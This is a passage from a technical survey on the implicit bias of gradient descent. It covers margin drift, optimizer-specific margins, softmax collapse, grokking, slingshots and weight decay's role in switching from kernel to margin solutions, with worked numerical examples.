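Lyu and Li also show that the norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, even slower than in the linear case. At this rate, the norm of a four-layer network grows by only about 41% between $t = 10^3$ and $t = 10^{12}$. If the smoothed margin doubles over the same period, the inequality implies that the weights turn by at most about 14 degrees in total. In a large network, a turn of that size could still change many predictions, but it allows little restructuring of the network late in training.

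There is a second limitation. In the linear case, the limit is the classifier with the largest possible margin. In a network, Lyu and Li can guarantee only that any limiting direction, suitably scaled, is a KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of the problem of minimizing $\|\theta\|^2$ subject to $y_i f(\theta; x_i) \ge 1$. At such a point,

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta f(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

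and only examples that lie exactly on the margin have a nonzero $\lambda_i$. This is a first-order condition, like a zero gradient, and it can hold where the margin is far from its maximum.

A model with two weights, $f(x) = u_1^2 x_1 + u_2^2 x_2$, shows that a direction can satisfy the KKT conditions without maximizing the margin. Let the only training example be $(1, 2)$ with label $+1$. The weight direction $(0, 1)$ has margin 2, while $(1, 0)$ has margin 1 but also satisfies the KKT conditions. Training that starts at $(1, 0)$ keeps that direction forever, because the gradient for $u_2$ is zero. From $(1, 0.1)$ the weights eventually turn toward $(0, 1)$, but with the exponential loss $u_2$ becomes as large as $u_1$ only near $t = 10^{127}$. A network can therefore keep its first solution under the late bias, either permanently or for longer than anyone could train.

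Lyu and Li's theorem doesn't rule out that the direction of the weights keeps changing forever, and they construct a smooth homogeneous function for which it circles endlessly. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that this can't happen for networks made of standard components, including linear, convolutional and ReLU layers. Once the loss is low enough, the direction follows a path of finite length and converges. The predictions therefore settle too, though the proof doesn't establish when. In one of Ji and Telgarsky's examples, the decision boundary of a network with 10,000 hidden units changed visibly after the network had classified every training point correctly.

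For very wide two-layer networks, the final solution is easier to describe. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) measure the size of a function by its variation norm. This is the smallest possible sum of absolute coefficients when the function is written as a weighted sum of hidden units whose weight vectors have length 1. Like the sum of absolute weights in the regression example, this norm favours solutions that use few distinct units. If the initial units point in every direction and training converges in direction, the infinitely wide network reaches the largest possible margin for this norm. The theorem requires a smooth activation function such as the squared ReLU and gives no convergence rate.

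They also show an early and a late bias appearing one after the other in a single run. They trained a wide ReLU network on two-dimensional data, starting from very large random weights (standard deviation 40). The network was lazy at first and approached the maximum-margin classifier of its initial NTK. With further training, it left this solution and converged to the maximum-margin classifier for the variation norm, which has a different decision boundary. Both classifiers separate the training data and there was no explicit regularizer, so implicit biases alone caused the switch. However, this is only one run on a simple dataset, and the first solution was visible only because they made the initial step size small in proportion to the large weights.

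### What speeds up the drift

The drift is slow mainly because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so the weights keep moving at a steady speed. Gronich and Vardi (2026) note in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that when the steps are very small, this changes only how fast the weights travel along their path. In the ten-point problem, weights that move at speed 1 reach the ratio 0.8 after about 14 units of time and 0.95 after about 61, compared with $6.6\times10^4$ and $10^{19}$ without normalization.

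For linear classifiers, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) used normalized gradients to improve the rate from $1/\log t$ to $\log t/\sqrt t$. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) reports that later work reached $1/t$, and introduces a method that converges exponentially fast. Lyu and Li tried a similar idea on MNIST by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. After 10,000 epochs, the margin of their convolutional network was about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 at a constant learning rate. By then the training loss had dropped below $10^{-800}$, which is too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to represent.

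Larger constant steps are a less reliable remedy, because an oversized step can leave training stuck at the early solution. Wu and Braverman (2023) prove in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that, with the logistic loss, the bias toward the maximum margin survives any constant step size, even one that makes the loss oscillate. With the exponential loss, large steps can make training diverge. But we can infer little from a guarantee about the limit about how long training takes to approach it. In the ten-point problem with the logistic loss, the ratio passes 0.8 after about 66,000 steps of size 1 or 6,600 steps of size 10. With step size 100, the first step lands at $(45, 5)$, where the gradient has almost vanished, and the ratio doesn't reach 0.8 for about $4\times10^{14}$ steps.

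### Which margin the optimizer maximizes

So far, the margin has been the worst score divided by the Euclidean length, or $\ell_2$ norm, of the weights. Other optimizers implicitly use other norms. For the single training point $(1, 2)$ with label $+1$, gradient descent from zero moves along $(1, 2)$, which maximizes the $\ell_2$ margin. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it changes every weight by the same amount and moves along $(1, 1)$. This direction maximizes the $\ell_\infty$ margin, which divides the worst score by the largest absolute weight instead. Both classifiers label the training point correctly, but for the input $(3, -2)$ the weights $(1, 2)$ give a score of $-1$ and the weights $(1, 1)$ give $+1$.

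Adam rescales each weight's step, which makes it behave much like sign descent. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove that for linear classifiers with shrinking step sizes, Adam approaches the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin. It also converges much faster than gradient descent. If the step size shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$, the gap between Adam's margin and the maximum shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/4}$. Halving the gap therefore multiplies the training time by at most about 16, whereas with gradient descent it squares the training time.

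A different optimizer can also keep the first solution from appearing. In the ten-point problem, sign descent raises both weights at the same speed, so their ratio is 1 from the start and the classifier never passes through the early solution near $(9, 1)$. Spectral updates similarly skip the low-rank solutions of linear networks.

Practical versions of Adam add a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the denominator of each update. When the gradients fall well below this constant, Adam turns into ordinary gradient descent and its bias shifts toward maximizing the $\ell_2$ margin. Zhang, Zou and Cao leave the constant out because the gradients get that small in few practical runs. If both weights are equal in the ten-point problem, the gradient for $w_2$ falls to $10^{-8}$ when the loss is about $10^{-7}$. A run that went well beyond this point could in principle approach one maximum-margin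 solution and later turn toward another.

Batch size can also affect which solution an optimizer converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the $\ell_2$ solution when it processes one example at a time, whereas full-batch Adam converges to the $\ell_\infty$ solution. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, converges to the $\ell_\infty$ solution for any batch size. Momentum alone doesn't change the limit of gradient descent, as Zhang and Cao (2026) note in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*.

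Gronich and Vardi extend these results to smooth homogeneous networks, assuming that the learning rate shrinks over time and the weights converge in direction. Adam then approaches a KKT point for the $\ell_\infty$ margin, and Muon approaches one for a margin that measures the weights by the largest singular value in any layer. In their experiments, two-layer networks were trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones until the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Normalized gradient descent ended with the largest $\ell_2$ margin, Adam and Signum with the largest $\ell_\infty$ margins, and Muon with the largest singular-value margin. The direction of the weights barely changed in the second half of training, when its cosine similarity to the final direction stayed above 0.99.

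These differences weaken the inference Singh and colleagues drew from the handwritten characters, that a bias toward small weights could not have removed copying. Their runs used weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, whereas Adam's late bias favours solutions whose largest weight is small. Copying could have a smaller sum of squared weights than the competing solution but a larger maximum weight. It is unknown whether Adam has this bias in transformers, since the theorems don't cover them.

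### A feature phase and a margin phase in a small transformer

Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, analyse a transformer that learns features and maximizes the margin in separate phases. The task is to decide whether a string of *a*'s and *b*'s contains an even total number of the pairs *ab* and *ba*, which is true exactly when the first and last letters match. The model has one attention layer, which computes a weighted average of the letters, followed by a linear layer that turns this average into a score.

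In the first phase, the attention layer learns to attend more to the first letter if it matches the last one, and to the second letter if it doesn't. This makes the two classes linearly separable, although the linear layer may still misclassify some strings. In the second phase, the attention layer hardly changes, while the linear layer's weights grow at least logarithmically and turn toward the maximum-margin separator of the attention outputs. In an experiment with strings of up to six letters, the logarithmic growth began around step 600.

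This clean division is partly due to the training schedule. Huang and colleagues lower the attention layer's learning rate by a constant factor after the first phase, a schedule they justify as an approximation of Adam. Their proof that the layer then stays almost fixed holds only for a limited number of steps.

The margin phase also doesn't displace anything the attention layer has learned. It finds the best linear classifier for existing features, and at first it may only be correcting errors. The drift could replace one set of features with another only if it acted on the layers that compute them, as it did in Chizat and Bach's experiment.

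## Growth of the logit scale and its effect on later learning

Most of each late update only makes the logits larger, which partly explains why the drift toward the maximum margin is so slow. In the ten-point problem of the previous section, the cosine between the update and the weights is 0.98 at $t = 10^3$ and 0.996 at $t = 10^6$. The update becomes a thousand times smaller between those two steps, and the part that turns the weights is only 9% of it at $t = 10^6$. Whether the growth of the logits helps a network leave its first solution or keeps it there depends on the optimizer, the task and the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

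### Larger logits, same predictions

Scaling up the logits of a correct classifier lowers the cross-entropy without changing any prediction, but it also shrinks the gradients, and not all by the same factor. With two classes, if the correct logit leads by $g$, its gradient has size $1/(1 + e^g)$. Here is what happens to two examples with leads of 3 and 5 as the logits grow:

| Logits multiplied by | Gradient, lead 3 | Gradient, lead 5 | Ratio |
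|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.0067 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.000045 | 54 |
| 4 | $6\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 3,000 |

The growing ratio turns a linear classifier toward the maximum-margin solution. But a network must learn any remaining features from a rapidly shrinking gradient.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call a change to the weights "naive loss minimization" if it lowers the loss just by multiplying every logit by the same factor. Lengthening the weight vector of a homogeneous network does this. For example, making it 1% longer raises the logits of a four-layer network by about 4%. In most other networks, enlarging the last layer does the same. Prieto and colleagues tracked the updates of small networks learning arithmetic modulo 113. After the networks had fitted their training data, the updates lined up closely with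 the direction of naive loss minimization, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers.

### When 1 plus a small number equals 1

In exact arithmetic, larger logits would slow learning but never stop it, whereas on a computer, rounding can stop it. In the usual 32-bit format, the next number after 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$, and a sum that falls between the two rounds to the nearer one. So $1 + e^{-g}$ rounds to exactly 1 once $e^{-g}$ is below $2^{-24}$, which happens when $g$ exceeds $24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$. In the 64-bit format, the limit is $53 \ln 2 \approx 36.7$.

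Standard software computes the probability of the correct class as $1/(1 + e^{-g})$, where $g$ is now the lead over all the wrong classes combined. Past the limit, the probability is exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient on the correct logit are exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The gradients on the wrong logits remain nonzero because the computer never adds them to 1. In the last row of the table, the second example has a lead of 20, so its correct logit would get no gradient in 32-bit arithmetic.

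How soon training reaches the limit depends on the optimizer. If the lead $g$ comes from a single weight whose gradient is $e^{-g}$, gradient flow takes about 17 million units of time to reach 16.6. Adam's steps hardly shrink with the gradient at this stage, so with a learning rate of 0.001 it reaches 16.6 in about 17,000 steps. The slow logarithmic growth described in the previous section therefore doesn't keep training from reaching the limit in practice.

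### Grokking without weight decay

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when softmax collapse began. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further. When they trained on only 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all, and higher precision didn't help. To check that the loss of the correct-class gradient was the cause, they artificially removed that gradient from a network that was starting to generalize, and it stopped improving too. The collapse also stopped generalization under stochastic gradient descent with normalized gradients, so the effect isn't specific to Adam.

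Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0, \\ \dfrac{1}{1 - x} & \text{if } x < 0, \end{cases}$$

which grows much more slowly. For logits of 10 and −10, softmax gives the wrong class a probability of $2\times10^{-9}$, while StableMax gives it 0.008, far from any rounding limit. With StableMax, the network that had been stuck on 40% of the pairs grokked without weight decay. Its weight norm grew substantially as it did so, which is further evidence that grokking doesn't need shrinking weights.

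The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

$$\nabla_\perp \mathcal{L} = \nabla \mathcal{L} - \frac{\theta \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta.$$

A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without a long memorization phase first. StableMax allows grokking to happen but still with a delay, while ⊥Grad removes most of the delay too. Prieto and colleagues conclude that scaling the logits causes the delay and that rounding makes it permanent.

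Neither remedy shows what ordinary cross-entropy would do in exact arithmetic. ⊥Grad is a rule added to limit the norm's growth, so it resembles an explicit regularizer. StableMax changes the late implicit bias as well as the rounding. With two classes and logits $z$ and $-z$, its gradient shrinks roughly like $1/z^3$, not exponentially. An example with a lead of 10 then has a gradient about 1.6 times as large as one with a lead of 12, and doubling all the logits raises this ratio only to about 1.7. With softmax, the same doubling raises it from about 7 to 55. StableMax therefore doesn't concentrate the gradient on the examples with the smallest leads, and the argument for a maximum-margin limit no longer applies.

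Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) run a cleaner test in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. They keep the loss the same but compute the gradient on the correct logit as $-e^{-g}/(1 + e^{-g})$. This is mathematically equal to the usual expression, but it avoids subtracting 1 from a number that has rounded to 1, which would lose $e^{-g}$. They trained a two-layer network on $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard gradient, test accuracy reached 61%, then fell to 23% when the lead $g$ reached 16.6, around step 1,250. With the corrected gradient, test accuracy rose smoothly to 85%.

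So generalization can continue while the logits keep growing, provided the gradients are accurate. But this network was already generalizing well before it reached the limit, so the experiment provides little evidence about a switch that starts late. The experiment also set the small constant in Adam's denominator to $10^{-16}$ instead of the usual $10^{-8}$, which keeps Adam's steps large even when the gradients are tiny.

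### Separating the logit scale from the weight norm

The logits usually grow with the weights, so changing the weight norm doesn't show which of the two matters. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, rescaled a network's weights after every step to hold their norm at a chosen value. The time to grok grew exponentially with that value. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, then kept the norm fixed and divided the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before computing the loss.

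The main network had two layers and learned modular addition from 40% of the pairs. For modulus 59, it grokked after 3,675 steps. Raising the norm by 15% delayed this to 12,600 steps. At that higher norm, a temperature of 1.5 brought the average length of the logit vector back to about its original value, and the network grokked after 4,700 steps. Truong interpolated to an exact match and estimates that restoring the logit scale removes 83% of the added delay for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97. The temperature hardly affected memorization, which took about 200 steps in every case.

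Truong also ran twelve combinations of norm and temperature for each modulus. In a regression, the logit scale alone explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time, and adding the norm raised this by only one or two percentage points. For modulus 59, norms 5% and 15% above the baseline, at different temperatures, gave the same logit scale of 20.9 and grokking times of 3,050 and 3,450 steps. The regression is weaker evidence than the temperature experiment because Truong measured the logit scale at the moment of grokking, when it was already a result of training.

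These runs don't show what implicit biases can do alone, because all of them used weight decay. In the runs with a fixed norm, the rescaling undoes nearly all of the effect of weight decay, since both operations multiply all the weight matrices by a common factor. But fixing the norm is itself an explicit constraint that stops the weights from growing, so the experiment compares different logit scales without letting any of them grow freely.

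The result may not generalize far beyond this network either. In a small transformer, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 at the higher norm cut the grokking time from about 16,100 to 3,500 steps, as expected. But the measured logit scale was slightly larger at the higher temperature (177 against 165), and the baseline transformer grokked after 1,238 steps with a logit scale of 208. Truong attributes the mismatch to erratic logits and gives no recovery figure for the transformer. So temperature affects the delay in both architectures, but the delay follows the logit scale only in the two-layer network.

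Another set of experiments on transformers seems to contradict Truong's result. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) multiplied the logits of a one-layer transformer by 10 while it learned addition modulo 113 with weight decay. Truong's result implies that this should have delayed generalization, but all ten runs generalized, after 21,900 epochs on average, compared with two of ten without the multiplier. Singh, Misra and Orvieto had also found that a larger multiplier sped up generalization at a fixed learning rate.

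The likely explanation is that a multiplier doesn't hold the logit scale constant when the weights can adjust. Weight decay can shrink the weights until the logits are about as large as before. Because Adam's steps are nearly constant in size, the smaller weights then change faster relative to their size. Truong's fixed norm prevents this adjustment. Measuring the logits during the runs with the multiplier would show whether the adjustment happened.

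### Limiting the logits

Other results from Hampton and colleagues support the view that uncontrolled growth is harmful. They trained transformers without weight decay and normalized the internal vectors to length 1, so that the logits could grow only through the output weights. None of these networks generalized within 50,000 epochs. When they also normalized the output weights and set the multiplier to 10, all ten runs generalized, after 1,240 epochs on average. In this setting, limiting the logits had the effect usually attributed to weight decay.

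Penalizing the logits directly can also be enough to produce grokking. Prieto and colleagues did this by adding the size of the logits to the loss. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi found the same effect in a linear classifier in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026). The delay before generalization grew without limit as they reduced the penalty toward zero.

Limiting the logit scale doesn't guarantee that a network finds a general solution. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) used a transformer whose vectors are normalized and whose logits always lie between −10 and 10. With 113 classes, the correct logit can lead all the wrong ones combined by at most $20 - \ln 112 \approx 15.3$, just short of the 32-bit limit. This transformer generalized without delay on modular addition and multiplication. On the composition of permutations of five objects, a transformer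 with the same normalization fit the training data perfectly in every run but never generalized. Yildirim argues that vectors of fixed length suit the circular patterns useful for modular arithmetic but not the structure of permutations.

### Slingshots

Rounding can also set off a late change. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated the modular division task of Power and colleagues with a two-layer transformer, Adam and no weight decay. Long after the network had fitted its training data, it went through repeated cycles. In each cycle, the last layer's weights grew quickly while the features hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the features changed rapidly, and the weight norm levelled off. Without weight decay, grokking almost always began at one of these spikes, which the paper calls slingshots. Slingshots appeared with Adam and similar adaptive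 optimizers but not with stochastic gradient descent.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trace the spikes to softmax collapse. The gradients on an example's logits should sum to zero, but after collapse the correct logit has no gradient, so only the small positive gradients on the wrong logits remain. These push the average output weight vector and the average feature vector in opposite directions, and each vector makes the other grow. Eventually the correct logit's lead on some example falls below the limit for collapse, and that logit's gradient returns.

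By then Adam's running estimate of the gradient size has become tiny, so dividing the returning gradient by it produces a very large step. In the classifier layer, a typical update jumped from about $10^{-5}$ to $4\times10^{-4}$, enough to make the predictions almost random. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes, as did forcing the logit gradients to sum to zero. Barron and colleagues' corrected loss also removes them.

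In Liu and colleagues' division run, test accuracy rose with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. The best-known switch without weight decay may therefore have been caused more by rounding errors than by a steady bias toward the general solution. The spikes come from the training procedure, without any penalty, but a large disturbance doesn't by itself favor one solution over another.

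The effect on generalization also varies. A spike caused the drop from 61% to 23% in Barron and colleagues' experiment. In another of their tasks, with weight decay, final test accuracy averaged 94% for networks with spikes and 100% for networks with the corrected loss. Thilak and colleagues found that raising the constant in Adam's denominator to $10^{-5}$ eliminated both the spikes and grokking, which suggests that the spikes were necessary for grokking. But Prieto and colleagues point out that too large a constant can itself stop learning when gradients are small. A division run with the corrected loss, no weight decay and the same number of steps would be a better test.

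### Whether scale growth drives the switch

In a linear classifier, growth of the scale drives the late change. If we start removing the scale component of the gradient at $t = 10$ in the ten-point problem and take very small steps, the weight norm stays at 2.4. The ratio $w_2/w_1$, which would otherwise approach 1, settles at 0.41, the direction with the lowest loss at that norm. The prediction for the probe input $(-0.8, 1)$, which flips when the ratio passes 0.8, never changes. The lowest-loss direction has a ratio above 0.8 only when the norm exceeds about 12.6. The early solution fades only because larger weights give the worst-classified example more relative influence on the gradient.

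In modular arithmetic, by contrast, the switch to the general solution doesn't appear to require logit growth. Networks generalize quickly when ⊥Grad or normalization limits the scale of the logits, so the loss must already favour the general solution at a moderate scale. Logit growth mostly delays the switch, which other forces drive, and in 32-bit arithmetic it can prevent the switch completely. Slingshots sometimes get training past this obstacle, but by accident. This applies to cross-entropy but not to squared loss, which fixes the scale of the outputs.

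A block of this kind would preserve a good first solution just as well as a poor one. If copying in the experiment with handwritten characters had pushed every training example past the rounding limit, the network would have learned stored labels more slowly or stopped learning them. But copying faded, so either the logits never grew that large or something kept the gradients from vanishing.

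## When the early kernel bias gives way to the late margin bias, with and without weight decay

Weight decay keeps the logits from growing without limit, which keeps the cross-entropy gradients from vanishing. Lyu and colleagues used weight decay to build the most complete theory of a solution switch so far. They start a network from large weights, which favour a kernel solution, and add very small weight decay, which slowly removes this preference. Their theorems predict when the switch happens.

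### How long the kernel solution lasts

The theory of Lyu and colleagues covers smooth homogeneous networks trained by gradient flow on the exponential loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. The weights start at $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed vector at which the network outputs zero for every input. So $\alpha$ scales the initial weights, whereas in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues it scales the output. Lyu and colleagues let $\alpha$ go to infinity while $\lambda$ shrinks like a power of $1/\alpha$, and assume the initial features can separate the training data.

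They prove two results about the time $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$:

- For any $c$ between 0 and 1, the network at time $\frac{1-c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$ is, in the limit, the maximum-margin classifier of its initial NTK.
- For any $c > 0$, the direction of the weights comes close to a KKT point of the network's own margin problem at some time between $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$ and $\frac{1+c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$.

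The usual argument for lazy training requires the weights to stay near their starting point, which weight decay makes impossible. Lyu and colleagues show that the weights shrink a great deal but hardly turn. If we write $\theta(t) = \alpha e^{-\lambda t}(\bar\theta + \delta)$, homogeneity gives

$$f(\theta; x) = (\alpha e^{-\lambda t})^L f(\bar\theta + \delta; x) \approx (\alpha e^{-\lambda t})^L\, \nabla f(\bar\theta; x)\cdot\delta.$$

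While the factor in front is large, a tiny $\delta$ is enough to fit the data, so the features stay nearly fixed. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and $L = 2$, the factor starts at a million and falls to 1 at $t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$. By then $\delta$ must be about as large as $\bar\theta$, and the linear approximation fails.

The proof of the second result starts from the penalized loss, which is already small. Gradient flow lowers this loss at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, so the gradient can't stay large for long. Once the gradient is nearly zero, the training examples' contribution to it nearly cancels $\lambda\theta$, the contribution from weight decay. This balance is the main part of the KKT condition. Reaching it takes little time compared with the time the weights take to shrink, so the switch looks sudden. The guarantee is weaker than the one for the kernel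 phase because it covers only a first-order condition, and only at some moments within the window.

Lyu and colleagues tested the roles of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ by training a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 97, using full-batch gradient descent with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. The network fitted its training pairs within $10^6$ steps while test accuracy stayed near chance, then jumped to 100% after about ten times as many steps. This timing roughly agrees with the theory, since a training time of $1/\lambda$ takes 5 million steps at their step size of 0.002. Larger initial weights or a smaller penalty delayed the jump, while too large a penalty eventually destroyed the training accuracy.

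*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that two-layer networks with quadratic units, trained on a regression version of modular addition, can't generalize in the kernel regime unless the training set includes nearly all the input pairs.

Lyu and colleagues point out that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every weight norm, so the norm must matter through its effect on training. This is an objection to an older explanation, that networks generalize only when their weight norm lies in a certain range.

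### The switch in a network with two inputs

The diagonal linear network from earlier sections, $f(x) = \sum_k (u_k^2 - v_k^2)\,x_k$, makes the switch easy to calculate. Start every $u_k$ and $v_k$ at $\alpha$, and train on the single point $(1, 2)$ with label $+1$. If $q$ is the score of this point, gradient flow with weight decay gives

$$\frac{du_k}{dt} = (2x_k e^{-q} - \lambda)\,u_k, \qquad \frac{dv_k}{dt} = (-2x_k e^{-q} - \lambda)\,v_k.$$

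The coefficients $w_k = u_k^2 - v_k^2$ are then

$$w_1 = 2s^2\sinh(\nu), \qquad w_2 = 2s^2\sinh(2\nu), \qquad s = \alpha e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $\nu$ grows from zero during training. These are the formulas that Woodworth and colleagues found for regression, except that $s$ was the fixed starting value there and now shrinks. Weight decay therefore takes the network through the solutions that smaller and smaller initial weights would have produced.

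The ratio $w_1/w_2$ depends only on $q/s^2$. When $q/s^2$ is small, the ratio is close to $1/2$, and the coefficients point along $(1, 2)$, the direction with the largest $\ell_2$ margin. When $q/s^2$ is large, the ratio is close to 0, and the coefficients point along $(0, 1)$, the direction with the largest $\ell_1$ margin (the worst score divided by the sum of the absolute coefficients). On the probe input $(3, -1)$, the prediction changes from $+1$ to $-1$ when the ratio falls below $1/3$, which happens at $q \approx 15.7\,s^2$.

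Training can reach this point in two ways. Weight decay shrinks $s$ exponentially while $q$ stays moderate. Without weight decay, $s$ stays at $\alpha$, and $q$ has to grow to $15.7\,\alpha^2$ at a roughly logarithmic pace. The approximate times at which the prediction changes are very different:

| Initial scale $\alpha$ | With $\lambda = 0.001$ | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | $5\times10^4$ |
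| 10 | 2,600 | $10^{676}$ |
| 100 | 4,900 | $10^{68{,}000}$ |

For $\alpha = 100$ with weight decay, the ratio falls from 0.48 at $t = 4{,}000$ to 0.31 at 5,000 and 0.12 at 6,000. This change takes a few multiples of $1/\lambda$, however large $\alpha$ is, while the wait before it grows with $\log\alpha$. The switch is therefore sharp only relative to the wait, and it is still fairly gradual at $\alpha = 100$.

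The training loss rises in this run, from about $10^{-7}$ soon after the first fit to $2.5\times10^{-4}$ at the end, because smaller weights come at the expense of some accuracy on the training point. So the second solution doesn't correct a training error left by the first. But the pull toward the second solution comes from an explicit regularizer.

### Grokking and misgrokking

Whether the late solution generalizes better depends on the data. In a grokking experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained on 256 inputs, each with $d = 10^5$ entries of $\pm1$ and a label that depends on only three of them. The early solution uses every entry, while the late bias favours classifiers that use few. By standard bounds, a classifier with the maximum $\ell_2$ margin needs on the order of $3d = 300{,}000$ examples to generalize, but one with the maximum $\ell_1$ margin needs only on the order of $3^2\log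 d \approx 100$.

A rough calculation shows why the early classifier fails. With so many input coordinates and so few examples, the maximum $\ell_2$-margin weights are nearly proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On that scale, each of the three relevant weights is about 128, and each irrelevant one is about 16 in absolute value. But the 100,000 irrelevant weights together add noise of about 5,000 to the score of a new input, so the expected test accuracy is between 51% and 52%. In the experiment, with $\lambda = 0.001$, the network quickly fitted the training set but failed on new inputs. Much later, its test accuracy rose sharply to 100%.

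To produce misgrokking, they chose data that suit the early solution. They drew Gaussian inputs, split them into two classes by a random direction $w^*$, and moved the classes apart along $w^*$ to leave a gap of width 25. With only 32 training points, the network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. After much longer training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing.

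The direction $w^*$ has a large $\ell_2$ margin but a small $\ell_1$ margin, because it uses all the inputs. The absolute entries of a length-1 vector spread evenly over $d$ inputs add up to $\sqrt d$, compared with 1 for a length-1 vector with a single nonzero entry. When $d$ is large, a classifier that separates the 32 points using a few chance patterns can therefore have a larger $\ell_1$ margin than $w^*$.

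This is the clearest case of a good early solution that fades. Both solutions classify every training point correctly, and the probe shows that the first one is lost completely. But the model is a linear classifier, and Lyu and colleagues designed the data so that the early and late biases would favor different solutions. The experiment also used weight decay, so it doesn't show that implicit biases alone can destroy a good solution in a run of realistic length.

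### Completing a multiplication table

The theorems have counterparts for squared loss. The early solution is then kernel regression with the initial NTK, and the late one satisfies the KKT conditions for fitting the data exactly with the smallest weights. The example is matrix completion, or filling in a matrix from some of its entries. The network represents the matrix as $W = UU^\top - VV^\top$ and starts from $U = V = \alpha I$.

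At this starting point, the NTK gives a similarity of zero to any two different entries, apart from mirror images across the diagonal. Fitting the known entries therefore leaves the unknown ones at zero. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a small multiplication table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? & 3\\ ? & ? & 6\\ 3 & 6 & ?\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 3\\ 0 & 0 & 6\\ 3 & 6 & 0\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3\\ 2 & 4 & 6\\ 3 & 6 & 9\end{pmatrix}$$

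The late solution minimizes the sum of the singular values, which favours low rank. This sum is 14.0 for the correct table and about 14.2 for the one with zeros. Both tables fit the known entries exactly, so this small difference is enough to favour the correct one.

In the full experiment, the network trained on 5% of the entries in a 97-by-97 table, with $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. It fitted these entries in about 10 steps, but the error on the others dropped only after about $10^6$ steps. The formula $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$ predicts 230,000 steps at the step size used, about a quarter of the observed number. The paper also proves that if a low-rank table has enough known entries and the starting weights include a small random disturbance, gradient flow eventually recovers the whole table approximately.

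### Removing weight decay from a classifier

Without weight decay, gradient descent on the exponential loss still drives a homogeneous network toward KKT points of the same margin problem, as the theorems on the slow margin drift show. The late margin bias in classification therefore doesn't depend on weight decay, although the network may reach a different KKT point without it. Weight decay makes the switch from the kernel bias to the margin bias much faster and more abrupt.

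Lyu and colleagues repeated their modular addition experiment without weight decay. They divided the step size by the current loss, which let them cover very long spans of gradient-flow time. Test accuracy rose slowly from about 0% to 100% between times $10^{10^2}$ and $10^{10^4}$ (a 1 followed by 100 zeros and a 1 followed by 10,000 zeros). They kept the steps small enough to rule out noise and instability as causes of this rise. If the norm grows at the rate that Lyu and Li proved for two-layer networks, it increases only about tenfold over this period.

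The training loss falls roughly like $1/t$, so it would be around $10^{-100}$ when test accuracy begins to rise. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax collapse sets in long before that, at a loss of around $10^{-7}$. Margin drift alone is therefore unlikely to explain why some networks grok without weight decay within a million steps. Adaptive step sizes, instabilities or the remaining training error are more likely explanations.

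Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, worked out how the initial scale and the training loss together determine the solution. They studied diagonal networks with $D$ layers, whose coefficients are $w_k = u_k^D - v_k^D$, trained on the exponential loss without weight decay. If training stops at loss $\epsilon$, the important quantity is

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha^D}{\log(1/\epsilon)}.$$

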